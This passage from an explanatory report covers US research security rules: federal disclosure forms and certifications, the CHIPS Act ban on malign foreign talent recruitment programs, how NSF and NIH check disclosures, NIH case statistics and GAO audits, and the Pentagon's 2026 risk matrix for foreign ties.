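| Visiting student | No | Depends on his project, the value of his help and her time | No |
| Start-up shares | No | No | Yes, if related to her university work |

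The summer post requires the most disclosure. She lists it on both forms and reports that it takes two months of her year, and her university must send NIH a translation of the German contract. The post fits the forms well because it is openly paid and takes a definite amount of time. The honorary title takes one line on the biographical sketch. If the Japanese university also gave her a laboratory and expected her to supervise work there, she would probably have to list the laboratory as an in-kind contribution.

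It is harder to say what she must disclose about the student. If he works on the project she is proposing to NIH, she describes his help in the section on facilities and other resources. If he works on something else, she reports his help as an in-kind contribution, provided it is worth at least $5,000 and takes some of her time. A student who visits for three weeks to learn a technique might not appear anywhere in her disclosures. In 2021, universities told COGR that they had difficulty determining when students counted as in-kind support. The student would not normally fill in a form himself, so NIH would not learn from him about his obligations to the government that pays his stipend.

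She discloses her shares in the start-up only to the university, and NIH learns of them only if the university finds a conflict. But if the company funds research in her lab, she lists the funding on the support form, and if it makes her its chief scientist, she lists that title on the biographical sketch. If a foreign state fund buys a third of the company, however, she adds nothing to either form, because her own tie to the company has not changed.

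### What the signature does

At the end of each form, the professor certifies that her information is "current, accurate, and complete." She also certifies that she does not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program. An assistant can fill in NIH's forms for her, but only she can certify them. The text above her signature warns that a misrepresentation or omission may lead to prosecution, and cites federal laws on false statements, false claims and fraud.

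Suppose the researcher leaves a post at a German university off her NIH forms, and nobody at NIH reads them closely. She has still signed and dated a statement that her list was complete. If an investigator finds her name on the university's website three years later, he can compare it with that statement. Without the form, her silence would have been hard to punish, since she could say that nobody had asked.

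He does not have to show that she leaked anything or that Germany gained from her work, which might be impossible to prove. Under section 223, the agency can cut off her funding or refer her to law enforcement if she knowingly left out support she had to disclose. Under its privacy notice, NSF can share what she wrote with other agencies and courts.

The word "knowingly" gives the researcher some protection, because an omission caused by misreading a vague instruction is a mistake rather than a lie. Such mistakes are likely, given the ambiguities over old posts and visiting students. The University of Washington's *Current and Pending (Other) Support* page tells researchers to have its sponsored programs office correct errors in forms they have already submitted. On the Department of Energy's *Current and Pending (Other) Support* form, the researcher certifies only to the best of her knowledge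 and belief, which is slightly fairer to someone who makes an honest mistake. But she also acknowledges that the agency has designated her as a covered individual, so she cannot easily claim that she didn't know the duty applied to her.

Someone willing to steal secrets is probably also willing to sign a false form. The signature is more useful to officials afterward, because a false statement is easier to prove than theft. An AI developer that copied the form would benefit less, because the main false-statements law covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction. If a researcher lied only to the developer, the developer would mostly have to rely on their contract, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity program.

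## The ban on malign foreign talent recruitment programs

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 bars federal agencies from funding a project if one of its covered individuals takes part in a malign foreign talent recruitment program, even if that person has disclosed it.

### Why governments recruit scientists abroad

A talent recruitment program is, roughly, a government's effort to attract scientists and engineers with money, laboratories or titles. The best-known example is the Thousand Talents Plan, which China launched in 2008 to bring leading researchers to its universities and companies. Many recruits were Chinese-born scientists who had built careers in the West. Some moved to China full-time, while others kept their jobs abroad and spent a few months a year there. Part-time recruits are more awkward for an American funder, because they keep their access to unpublished work in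 an American lab while taking on obligations to a second employer.

Governments run these programs to gain expertise that would take years to develop at home, and often to win back emigrants. The US Department of Energy's definition, given in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *DOE Definition of a Foreign Government Talent Recruitment Program* (2019), describes many of the programs as part of a national strategy to save money on basic research and concentrate investment on military development or emerging technology.

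Governments friendly to the United States also recruit foreign researchers. In 2025 Britain put £54 million into attracting them and the European Union €500 million, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Will higher education researchers leave for opportunities abroad?* France, Germany and the Netherlands started their own programs while the Trump administration was canceling research grants. An American does nothing wrong by accepting one of these offers, and the same can be true of accepting a Chinese offer.

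Whether a program counts as malign depends largely on what its contract requires. In her presentation *Promoting and Protecting the U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise*, Keiser (2022), then NSF's head of research security, warned that contracts can set quotas for publications, patents, outside funding and the recruitment of other foreign researchers.

### The ordinary program

Section 10631 of the act gave the White House science office 180 days to define a foreign talent recruitment program, but the office took about a year longer. *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, by the office's director (Prabhakar, 2024), defines one as any program, position or activity in which a foreign government, or an entity based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country, compensates a person. Compensation includes cash, research money, free foreign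 travel, honorary titles, career advancement and anything else of more than trivial value.

Read literally, this definition covers a consulting job for a software company in Toronto, because it does not require any recruitment. A footnote in the guidelines cites a narrower definition from the Government Accountability Office, which covers only efforts that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds to recruit scientists or students.

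A federally funded researcher may belong to an ordinary talent program if she discloses it. People who work for the funding agencies may not belong to any talent program, although the guidelines exempt peer reviewers. The stricter rule makes sense because agency staff help decide who gets the money. ChinaTechNews' *Professor's alleged role in China programmes leads to ban from US funding* (2026) describes a professor who, according to NSF's inspector general, took part in two Chinese talent plans while overseeing grants at the agency from 2015 to 2017. Separate documents allege that he helped award grants to at least seven scientists who had also failed to disclose their membership in one of the plans.

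### What makes a program malign

Section 10638, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets three requirements for a program to count as malign: a benefit, an improper act or condition in return, and a sponsor of concern. The benefit can be anything that would count as compensation in an ordinary recruitment program, so this requirement excludes very little.

In return for the benefit, at least one of the following must apply to the researcher:

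- She transfers intellectual property, materials, data or other nonpublic information abroad without authorization. This covers anything that a US entity owns or that someone developed with a federal grant, even if the foreign government helped pay for it.
- She has to recruit trainees or other researchers into the program.
- She sets up a laboratory or company, or takes a job or appointment, with a foreign institution in violation of the terms of her federal grant.
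- She cannot end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances.
- The program limits her ability to carry out her federal grant, or requires work that substantially duplicates it.
- She has to apply for and win money from the sponsoring government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient.
- She has to leave her US institution or funder out of her acknowledgments, contrary to their rules.
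- She has to hide her participation from her employer or the federal agency.
- She has a conflict of interest or commitment that violates the terms of her federal grant.

The ban covers only programs sponsored by a country of concern, an entity based in one, or an academic institution or talent program on the Section 1286 list. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country that the Secretary of State designates. The Section 1286 list is the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions and programs that it judges to threaten US research.

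Only one of the listed acts is a leak. Five others are terms that an official could find by reading the contract: duties to recruit, to seek foreign grants, to omit acknowledgments and to conceal, and the lack of a way to end the contract. An official who finds one of these terms does not need to prove a leak, just as with a false disclosure form. Nonpublic information "owned by a United States entity" would also include an AI developer's secrets, so a federally funded professor who passed on what she learned from an unreleased model could fall under the ban.

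The last item on the list is the hardest to apply. Congress wrote that the benefit must come "in exchange for" the researcher's having a conflict of interest or commitment, but sponsors normally pay for work, which may then create a conflict. It is unclear whether an unintended conflict meets the test.

### How the parts join, and the attempt to clarify them

*What is a Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP)?* (2024), a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, divides the test into three parts. An arrangement is malign only if it meets the first part and matches at least one item in each of the other two.

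The statute itself is harder to follow because its definition has two halves and mentions countries of concern only in the second, which covers sponsors. The first half covers the benefit and the acts, and refers to any "foreign country". The word "and" joins the halves, so a program must meet both. A French university's contract that was nearly impossible to leave would not be malign unless the program also had a sponsor of concern, though someone who read only the first half might think it was.

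In March 2024 a Republican and a Democrat introduced H.R. 7686 to fix this. The bill would have added "of concern" after every "foreign country" and merged the two halves. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *House Report 118-653* (2024), the original wording caused "unnecessary and unintended confusion". The committee approved the bill 38 to 0. The bill apparently never became law, since the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* page still gave the two-part test in August 2026.

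H.R. 7686 would also have removed the Pentagon's list from the definition, so a listed university outside the countries of concern would have counted only if it was funded by or affiliated with one of them. The bill would have extended the definition to cover benefits that a country of concern provides indirectly.

### Talks, conferences and students

Section 10632 protects several kinds of international work. Agencies' policies may not prohibit researchers from:

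- giving scholarly talks or publishing scientific information that no other law controls;
- taking part in conferences, exchanges and research projects that involve open and reciprocal sharing of scientific information and aim to advance international understanding of science;
- advising a foreign student, or writing a recommendation at the student's request;
- doing other international work that the agency's head approves.

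Prabhakar used the last category to exclude many routine activities from the definition of even an ordinary talent program. These activities include Fulbright programs, international peer review panels, sabbaticals, visiting scholarships, membership in bodies such as the Royal Society, and prizes such as the Nobel. Sabbaticals and visiting scholarships are excluded only if they do not conflict with the agency's interests, which leaves the agency some discretion.

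The protection does not apply if an institution or program on the Pentagon's list funds, organizes or manages the activity. Agencies may then prohibit the activity, but a talk at a listed university does not automatically meet the test for a malign program, because the speaker would still have to get a benefit in return for one of the acts named in the definition.

Some universities and research organizations misstate these rules. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Definition of MFTRPs According to the Chips & Science Act of 2022* lists the protected activities but omits the exception, so a reader could assume that a conference run by a listed university is protected. The University of Montana's *Talent Recruitment Programs* page makes the exception too broad. It removes the protection if the sponsor is any academic institution based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, whether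 or not the Pentagon has listed it.

### What researchers and universities certify

Each covered individual must certify on her application forms that she is not in a malign program, and must certify it again every year of the grant. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has applied the ban to awards made since May 20, 2024. Since June 2025, it has required the yearly certification from the scientists who lead its projects, and it plans to extend the requirement to other senior researchers, according to its *Research security at NSF* page. Project leaders certify online, once a year for all their awards.

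The university certifies that it has told its covered researchers about the rules and that they have made their own certifications. It does not have to vouch that those certifications are true.

The ban applies only to current participation. A researcher who left a malign program the day before applying could truthfully certify that she was not in one. Agencies may still manage the risk from her past membership, but the statute does not make her ineligible.

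The federal ban also applies only where there is federal funding. It doesn't cover a professor who studies an AI model with only a company's support, but her university's own rules may. Harvard University's *Policy on Participation in Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2024) covers all sponsored research, whoever pays for it. Montana covers unsponsored research as well, according to the University of Montana's *Introduction to Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs and Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*.

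Congress also required agencies to carry out these rules without targeting, stigmatizing or discriminating against people because of their race, ethnicity or national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also prohibits such discrimination in university programs that receive federal money. An official may therefore ask a researcher about her contract with a university in Wuhan, but may not treat her as a suspect because she was born there.

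### Three invented arrangements

Suppose a computer scientist with an NSF grant signs a contract with a Chinese provincial government, which pays her $80,000 a year and gives her a laboratory at a local university. In return, she must bring two new researchers into the program each year and keep the contract secret from her American employer. The program is clearly malign because she gets a benefit, the sponsor is part of a country of concern, and the contract contains two of the listed terms.

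Suppose a colleague flies to Beijing to lecture on published work at a university that is not on the Pentagon's list. The university pays for his flight and hotel, and he promises only to give the lecture. Accepting free foreign travel from an institution in a country of concern meets two parts of the test. But the federal ban allows the trip because he has done none of the listed acts and the statute protects scholarly talks.

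A third researcher accepts an unpaid honorary professorship at the same university for three years. In her appointment letter, the university asks her to "help attract outstanding young scholars," and neither side can end the arrangement without the other's consent. The title counts as a benefit and the university as a sponsor of concern, so whether the ban applies depends on those two terms. "Help attract" is probably a duty to recruit if it obliges her to bring people into the same program, but probably not if it means mentioning job openings to students. The consent requirement might count as a contract that she cannot leave, although the case for that would be weak if the university readily agreed to resignations.

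Before signing, she could ask the university to delete the first phrase and let her resign on a month's notice. She could then show the revised letter to her American university and disclose the title. If nothing else in the arrangement violates the terms of her grant, those changes should make it lawful.

### Conduct, origin and caution

Supporters of the ban can argue that it targets conduct rather than origin. An American-born professor and a Chinese-born colleague who sign the same contract both become ineligible, while a Chinese citizen with no such contract does not. NSF likewise describes research security as a matter of ethical behavior "regardless of background or origin".

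Two of the four cases on the National Science Foundation's page show why contract terms matter. In one, a scientist took leave from an American university to visit family abroad and held a foreign appointment during that leave. When NSF's inspector general demanded information about outside employment, the scientist refused, citing the foreign employer's restrictions. In the other, a professor's company won federal grants for research the professor had already completed at a foreign institution. A court later convicted the professor of crimes including conspiracy to defraud the United States.

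None of the four cases includes proof that anyone passed secret technology to a foreign state. They are better evidence of dishonesty and misuse of grants than of leaks. NSF also associates malign programs with harmful behavior, but the association is partly true by definition, since a program counts as malign only if it involves one of the listed acts or conditions.

Critics can reply that half of the test does concern origin, though the sponsor's rather than the researcher's. A contract that a researcher cannot leave is malign if a Chinese university offers it, but usually not if a French one offers the same terms. Chinese-born scientists are also more likely to have ties to Chinese institutions, so the rule will probably affect them more often even if officials apply it fairly. Supporters can reasonably answer that the ban exists because of what certain governments, not including France's,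 might do with the research.

The other main objection is that the terms are so broad that cautious people will avoid lawful ties. An honorary title counts as a benefit, as a salary does. A professor who must certify every year that she has no malign tie may decide a harmless title isn't worth the risk. Her university has little reason to talk her out of this, since it could share the blame for a mistake and may gain nothing from the title. Montana's wording suggests that some universities already prefer a rule stricter than the federal one. NSF says it designed its process for reviewing risky proposals to avoid discouraging useful research through excessive caution.

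A title alone never makes an arrangement malign. NSF has published eight anonymized examples of malign contracts to show researchers what to look for. According to a summary by the Association of American Universities, *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (H.R. 4346) Research Security Provisions* (2022), an agency that wants to remove a researcher from a project because of a foreign contract must explain why and let her respond and appeal. These safeguards help most if she has the contract and someone qualified to read it. A junior researcher with a vague invitation and a week to answer may still find it easier to decline.

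## How disclosures are checked, and what the checks miss

Researchers certify their own federal disclosure forms, so checking a form requires comparing it with another record of the same person's work. That record is usually a scientific paper, because papers list researchers' affiliations and funders.

### Matching a form with papers and patents

NSF has published its method in some detail. In its guidelines for research security analytics, NSF (2023) lists its outside data as two large databases of scientific papers, Scopus and Web of Science, and the records of the US patent office. Its analysts look for:

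- an affiliation on a paper that the researcher left off her proposal;
- a funder acknowledged in a paper but missing from her list of current and pending support;
- a patent filing missing from the inventions she reported to NSF.

If the biology professor with the summer post in Germany left that post off her NSF forms but listed the German university on a paper, a search could flag the difference. An analyst would then have to establish that the author and the grant holder are the same person. NSF accepts several kinds of evidence for a match, such as a name plus an email address, a full name plus a department or institution, or a researcher ID number.

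Such rules can produce false matches and miss real ones. Two chemists called Wei Zhang at one large university would match on name and institution, so a lot depends on the person who reviews the result. NSF does not let its staff report or act against anyone based on the software's output alone. A professor who publishes her foreign work under only the foreign university's name, with an email address there, may not match. The method works best on people who disclosed a tie in their publications but not to their funder.

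These comparisons work worst on ties that produce no papers or patents. An American consultant whose foreign contract requires him to report what he learns about AI models would probably pass every comparison if he never published anything from the job.

NSF also limits what its analysts may search for. They may list everyone who won an award in 2020 and published with institutions in a country of concern. They may not search by nationality, citizenship or names typical of a particular group, and even filtering for people with doctorates from French universities breaks the rules.

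Once an analyst finds a plausible mismatch, NSF's research security office can write to the university's sponsored research office, but not to the researcher. It asks for an answer within 30 days and tells the university to do nothing yet except supply information. If the university confirms the mismatch, NSF can refer it to its lawyers, its grants division or its inspector general, an independent office that investigates fraud. Program officers, who help choose which proposals to fund, are not allowed to run these searches themselves, but they may pass on what they come across, such as an unfamiliar foreign funder thanked in a grantee's new paper.

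NSF does not yet apply TRUST, its fullest security review, to everything it funds. In *Protecting American Innovation*, Keiser (2026) told a House committee that TRUST began with quantum research in fiscal 2025 and spread to numerous technology programs in 2026. NSF expects to add more from late fiscal 2027 if it has the resources. Keiser also argued that funding agencies have a distinct advantage in finding hidden ties because they can analyze disclosure forms from a great many researchers together. A single AI company would have far fewer forms to compare.

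### Tips, referrals and subpoenas

An inquiry can also start with an odd document or a complaint from colleagues. In an anonymized case the National Science Foundation describes, a research abstract credited an NSF award to an American university but listed all its authors, including the scientist who led the award, under foreign organizations. Public information then pointed to a foreign post the scientist held while on leave to visit family. In another case, members of a scientific association complained about a colleague, and the association found that the colleague had leaked reviewers' names and scores. NSF's inspector general separately found several undisclosed foreign affiliations.

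Unlike the research security office, the inspector general can subpoena documents, but a subpoena is much harder to enforce when the documents or the researcher are abroad. One scientist handed over a few papers, including part of an application to a foreign talent program, then resigned and left the country. NSF barred the scientist from federal awards for a fixed term, partly for failing to answer the subpoena. Nobody brought a court case, and the full terms of the arrangement may never have become known.

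According to Keiser, NSF's actions on referrals from its inspector general include 16 government-wide debarments or voluntary exclusions, 17 government-wide suspensions, 20 terminated awards and 72 suspended awards. She puts the money recovered, redirected or protected from misuse at over $20 million. Researchers or universities paid back only part of that total.

Other cases come from the FBI, which may have information that no public database contains, or from universities that find and report a problem. A university's inquiry depends partly on what the researcher and the foreign employer tell it. In *Examining Federal Science Agency Actions*, a statement to Congress, Lauer (2024), then the official in charge of outside grants at NIH, described "comfort letters" from foreign institutions that contained demonstrably false information. He concluded that the institutions could only have meant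 to mislead American universities and agencies.

Some universities did not collect enough information. In a 2022 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 277 institutions with NIH grants, or 45%, did not require researchers to disclose all of their stakes in private companies (The Washington Times, 2022). More than two thirds of grantees failed at least one disclosure requirement, according to *OIG sees deficits in NIH vetting of grantees* (McCarty, 2022). The survey predates the common forms, and universities may have improved since.

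### Checking everyone or waiting for an allegation

Agencies differ in whether they look for omissions before anyone raises a suspicion. *Research Security* (January 2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit mainly about discrimination, compared five agencies. According to the audit, the Pentagon and NSF check researchers' disclosures in proposals against public and commercially available information. The Department of Energy reviews proposals before selecting them and again during the project. NASA and NIH review a proposal or project when someone suspects or reports improper foreign influence.

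If the biology professor had left her German post off both agencies' forms, NSF could have discovered it from a paper, even if no one had complained. NIH would probably have needed a tip, possibly from NSF, which can share a confirmed mismatch with other agencies.

NIH officials describe their practice more favorably. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that NIH reviews researchers' disclosures throughout the life of a grant. Both accounts can be true, because an official who reads a form carefully can notice that someone has promised fourteen months of work in one year but has no way to see a job that isn't listed.

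Small companies that apply for federal research money are checked more in advance, because a 2022 law requires agencies to investigate them for foreign risks. But by August 2025, only three of twelve recommended practices were in use at every agency GAO examined, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns Agencies Face Foreign Risks in SBIR, STTR Programs*.

### The October 2026 audit of NIH

In its second audit of NIH, *Research Security*, released on October 16, 2026, GAO found that NIH had put in place 14 of the 15 federal research security requirements GAO reviewed. NIH was still working with other agencies on the remaining one, which concerns universities' certification that they run research security programs. NIH could therefore comply with nearly all of the requirements and still have no routine way to find what researchers fail to disclose.

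GAO found that NIH relies heavily on what researchers and universities report about themselves. Before making an award, NIH consults the outside sources that its risk assessment requires, but it generally does not verify disclosures further unless it receives an allegation. GAO objected that foreign interference often involves ties that people fail to disclose.

NIH can also remain unaware of a researcher's ties even when the researcher follows every disclosure rule. It does not require researchers to disclose all their past affiliations, and they must report a foreign component of a project only if a significant part of the work takes place outside the United States. NIH might therefore never learn about a laboratory that employed a researcher until a few years ago, or about a foreign colleague with a small role in the project.

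From 2017 through 2025, NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference. It found disclosure violations in 264 cases. NIH or the university acted in 223 of these, for example by barring the person from NIH awards, and neither acted in the other 41.

That leaves 433 allegations without a finding, but NIH did not necessarily clear all of those researchers. In the data behind its January audit, GAO used "no violation" for cases in which NIH had not contacted the university. *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* (Valdez, 2025) confirmed that NIH closes most allegations internally, without contacting anyone. Many of those allegations may have been baseless, but a fuller inquiry might have found violations in others.

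### NIH's own count of its cases

NIH published its own figures four months before the audit. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations involving 721 scientists since 2017 and focuses on the 273 cases in which NIH contacted a university or other institution between 2018 and June 12, 2026.

These figures can't be combined with GAO's. GAO counted allegations only through 2025, and its 264 cases are those with a disclosure violation. NIH's main result covers only serious violations and only the 273 cases NIH took to institutions.

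NIH found at least one serious violation in 236 of the 273 cases, or 86.4%. It counts a violation as serious if the scientist failed to disclose grant support, a talent program award, equity, a patent or another financial conflict of interest. Undisclosed grant support was the most common, found in 197 cases. NIH found no violation in 10 cases, and 26 reviews were still open. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases.

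The consequences for the scientists were often severe. 179 lost their places on NIH grants, including 122 who resigned or lost their jobs and 57 whose institutions excluded them from grants. NIH also removed 214 from peer review, in which scientists judge one another's grant applications. The government received repayments or reached agreements for them in 55 cases, worth $39.6 million in total, including $17.7 million from six cases that the Justice Department resolved. Only three scientists were convicted of crimes, and there were three civil settlements over false claims.

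The table shows how the cases began. NIH reports the results for each source as shares of all 273 cases, so the percentages here are recalculated as shares of each row.

| Source of the case | Cases | First contact in 2018–2019 | Serious violation | Undisclosed talent award | Resigned or lost job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 96 | 110 (81%) | 50 (37%) | 47 (35%) |
| Institution's own report | 85 | 20 | 75 (88%) | 41 (48%) | 46 (54%) |
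| FBI | 53 | 42 | 51 (96%) | 49 (92%) | 29 (55%) |

NIH staff found most of their cases by noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published work. Those cases involved undisclosed grants about twice as often as undisclosed talent awards, while nearly all of the FBI's cases involved a talent award. NIH's figures are consistent with two explanations for this difference. Papers name funders and employers but rarely mention a recruitment contract, so NIH's method may miss more talent awards than grants. Or the FBI may have looked specifically for members of talent programs, in which case its high figure reflects its choice of targets.

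NIH staff started 96 cases in 2018 and 2019 but only 39 in the six and a half years since, while cases that institutions reported themselves rose from 20 to 65. Valdez thinks the shift toward self-reporting probably reflects better awareness and compliance at universities, not more interference. This is plausible, but the number of cases also depends on how hard anyone looks, so the overall decline since 2019 could mean fewer hidden ties, fewer searches or better hiding.

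### Hidden ties and actual leaks

A researcher can hide a grant without leaking information. A scientist who hid Chinese funding may have been paid twice for the same work, promised more time than she had, or sent unpublished data abroad. NIH's table would show the same violation in each case, and it has no category for theft or the unauthorized transfer of information.

Peer review comes closest, because reviewers read other scientists' unpublished plans. According to Lauer, NIH's concern began in 2016, when it learned of inappropriate activities by reviewers with ties to foreign talent programs or other foreign entities. But NIH's summary does not count the reviewers who broke confidentiality. The 214 removals from peer review cannot be used as that count, since NIH might remove a reviewer over an undisclosed grant alone.

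The 86.4% figure comes from cases that NIH pursued because they already looked suspicious, so it cannot be applied to researchers in general. Lauer said in February 2024 that fewer than 1% of about 40,000 lead scientists with NIH funding had been linked to foreign interference concerns. That figure does not show how many have hidden ties either, because NIH had not investigated the rest in the same way.

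People who want stricter checks can point out that NIH usually found something when it asked a university, but years of tips and searches implicated very few scientists, which may mean the problem is small. To settle this, NIH could investigate a random sample of forms as thoroughly as it did the cases the FBI referred. It could then estimate how often researchers conceal ties, but not how often they leak.

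### Short visits and earlier affiliations

Another group of researchers may escape the checks without concealing anything. In October 2026, Digital Science, a research data and software company, published a study by Xueying Han of researchers with ties to restricted entities, which are organizations on official US or allied security lists. The study used more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal funding, covering about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations.

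Among researchers affiliated with both a restricted entity and an American institution, 48.2% (14,549 people) held the American affiliation for two years or less. That implies about 30,000 researchers with both affiliations, or fewer than 2% of those the study covered. During a visit, a researcher's affiliation of record is usually the American host, so existing disclosure processes may miss the earlier tie to the restricted entity. Visiting students and postdocs would seldom sign the federal forms anyway.

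But an affiliation on a paper is weak evidence of risk. A visitor may have left the listed university for good, and the study does not show that any of the 14,549 broke a rule or passed on information. Han wants institutions to screen all researchers consistently and to set cooling-off periods where the research is sensitive enough. Digital Science has a commercial interest in the first recommendation because, according to its *Strengthen research security*, its products screen researchers for foreign affiliations and links to flagged institutions.

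Its other main finding, which does less to help its sales, is that the share of federally supported papers with a restricted-entity affiliation fell 30% from 2018 to 2025. Some of that fall could reflect real changes in collaboration, and some could come from authors who have learned that agencies read affiliations and now leave them off. Those omissions would make the data worse for checking forms and for measuring the trend.

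Access to equipment poses a similar problem that is closer to an AI developer's. NSF funds the ACCESS program, which gives researchers time on supercomputers. After questions from a House committee, NSF found a number of ineligible users and closed their accounts, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). The committee presented this as proof that strong oversight works, but those users already had accounts when NSF found them ineligible.

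## How agencies decide what to do about a disclosed tie

A researcher can fully disclose a foreign tie and still lose a grant because of it. Officials can accept the tie, refuse to fund the project, or ask for mitigation, meaning changes that reduce the risk. The Pentagon uses a risk matrix to decide.

### The Pentagon's matrix

The current matrix comes from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It covers key researchers on fundamental research proposals, and officials apply it only to proposals they have already selected for possible funding. It took effect by May 8, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026).

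| Factor | Funding prohibited | Mitigation required, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | The researcher is in a malign program now | She was in one, or a co-author is |
| Foreign funding | Never | She received money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Never | She patented a US-funded invention in a country of concern, or for an entity connected to one, before filing in the United States; she filed first in another foreign country and did not disclose it; or she shares a patent with someone at a listed entity |
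| Listed entities | The project involves joint research with a listed entity or its employees, or would fund them | She held a post at a listed entity, or a co-author is affiliated with one |

A researcher with none of these ties needs no mitigation. The matrix has no level at which mitigation is only recommended. In its January 2026 audit, GAO had described three categories in the risk profiles of the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and NIH: mitigation required, recommended or not needed. Pentagon officials now have less choice about whether to require mitigation, but they still decide case by case which measures to ask for.

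Agencies can act on an "indicator" of a tie, such as a line in a résumé, an announcement on a university's website or a social media post. The definition of an affiliation includes unpaid, visiting and honorary posts but excludes students. A doctorate from Beihang University, which is on the Pentagon's list, does not count as an affiliation, but a postdoctoral post there does.

The rule on funding covers far more organizations than the lists do. One ground for counting an organization as a foreign entity of concern is that the government of a country of concern has jurisdiction over it, which is true of practically every company and university in China.

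The rule on patents has a gap. A researcher who patents a federally funded invention in Germany before filing in the United States, and discloses this, meets none of the conditions for required mitigation. But she doesn't qualify for "no mitigation needed" either, because that level requires filing first in the United States. Presumably the program office decides what to do in such cases.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) compares the new matrix with the previous year's. The Pentagon shortened the period it reviews from ten years to five, although officials may still consider older ties as part of the overall risk. It also now uses thirteen government lists instead of four. Some of the new lists have little to do with stolen research, such as one from the law against importing goods made with Uyghur forced labor.

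An entity counts as listed if it is on a list when officials review the proposal. A researcher who took a visiting post in 2023 at a university that no agency had listed could therefore need mitigation if the Pentagon listed the university in 2026. An entity can also come off a list. The Pentagon added the drug-research company WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and a court ordered a preliminary injunction in August, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The Pentagon then removed the company but kept the right to list it again. The Pentagon also added Alibaba and Baidu in June, so an AI researcher who wrote a paper with someone at either company in the past five years would need mitigation as long as that company stays on the list.

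Co-authorship causes the most practical trouble. Hogan Lovells points out that many papers have international authors who contributed very little, and a researcher may not know all of them. The Pentagon has asked universities to explain such links and reduce the risk, though under its matrix co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal.

### One researcher's ties

Suppose the Air Force has selected a materials scientist's proposal for possible funding. She has disclosed everything:

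- She was a visiting professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology, a listed university, until 2020.
- In 2024 a Chinese battery company that is on no list paid for $30,000 of research in her lab.
- In 2023 she published a paper with eleven co-authors, one of them at Fudan University, which is listed. She has never met him.
- In the new project, she plans to use an electron microscope at Tianjin University, also listed.

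The Pentagon cannot fund research that uses a listed entity's equipment, so it cannot fund the project with this microscope. She can rewrite the proposal to use a microscope in Ohio. The post in Harbin ended more than five years ago, so it no longer requires mitigation, although it would have counted under the 2025 matrix.

The company's money and the co-author still require mitigation. The Air Force might accept a letter explaining what the co-author did and a promise from the researcher to take no more Chinese money during the grant. A stricter program office might ask for more, since the matrix does not prescribe particular measures. The biology professor's posts in Germany and Japan would need no mitigation, provided neither university is on a list.

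None of the four factors concerns the subject of the research. The scientist's ties would put her in the same row of the matrix whether she studied armor or the history of ceramics, though officials could presumably consider the subject when choosing a mitigation.

### Other agencies, and the measures they use

According to GAO, Department of Energy staff start by assessing how risky a funding opportunity is, before they announce it, and use that assessment to decide what to review. A research security office then works with the department's intelligence office to identify risky ties and recommends mitigation to the program that would pay for the work. An AI developer would probably find this project-first order more useful than the Pentagon's, because giving someone a model's weights calls for closer review than letting her observe its activations.

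NIH's written measures for financial conflicts resemble older conflict-of-interest practice. A researcher can disclose the financial interest publicly, change the research plan, or reduce or give up the interest.

NSF has the least settled scheme of the three. In the TRUST pilot, its research security staff flag possible concerns and can ask the university for more information. A team of five or six people from across NSF then decides whether the project needs a mitigation plan. But NSF had not specified which ties count as risks, how serious each one is or when it would act. Officials told GAO that they were handling mitigation ad hoc and wanted to learn from the pilot before writing the rules. GAO replied that interim rules would make the pilot more informative.

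NASA had no written process for mitigation either, and in April 2025 it dissolved the office responsible for developing one. But Congress, through the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it.

Agencies can choose from several measures:

- removing the researcher from the project;
- requiring her to end a tie or sell a financial interest;
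- adding special terms to the award, which might include extra reporting, or asking for further certifications;
- training;
- limits on travel.

These measures protect against different risks. Training helps prevent careless sharing of data, but it would hardly stop someone who intends to pass it on. Ending a contract that obliges a researcher to report to a foreign sponsor removes the obligation, but she still has what she knows. Removing her from the project is the surest way to protect its future results, but it can also be the most disruptive measure, because the project may lose the person who understands it best.

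### The Section 1286 list and the bans in law

The Pentagon updated its own list in July 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, along with six talent programs, including the Thousand Talents Plan. Many of the institutions are plainly military, such as the Rocket Force Engineering University, but others are large civilian universities, including Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Moscow State University.

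The department describes the listed institutions as "confirmed to be engaging in activities that threaten U.S. national security interests." It publishes each one's name and country but no evidence or reason for listing it. A listing can also cover only part of an institution, as with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which is on the list although the university itself is not.

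Congress attached a funding ban to the list in two annual defense laws, described in Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). Section 238 of the fiscal 2025 law bars the Pentagon from giving a university a grant or contract for the specific purpose of fundamental research in collaboration with a listed academic institution or its employees. Section 215 of the next year's law extended the ban to fiscal 2026 money. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular award if that serves national security, but must report each waiver to Congress, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024).

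The Pentagon's own policy is wider than the statute and applies the ban to all thirteen lists. It would presumably remain in force even if the statutory ban lapsed.

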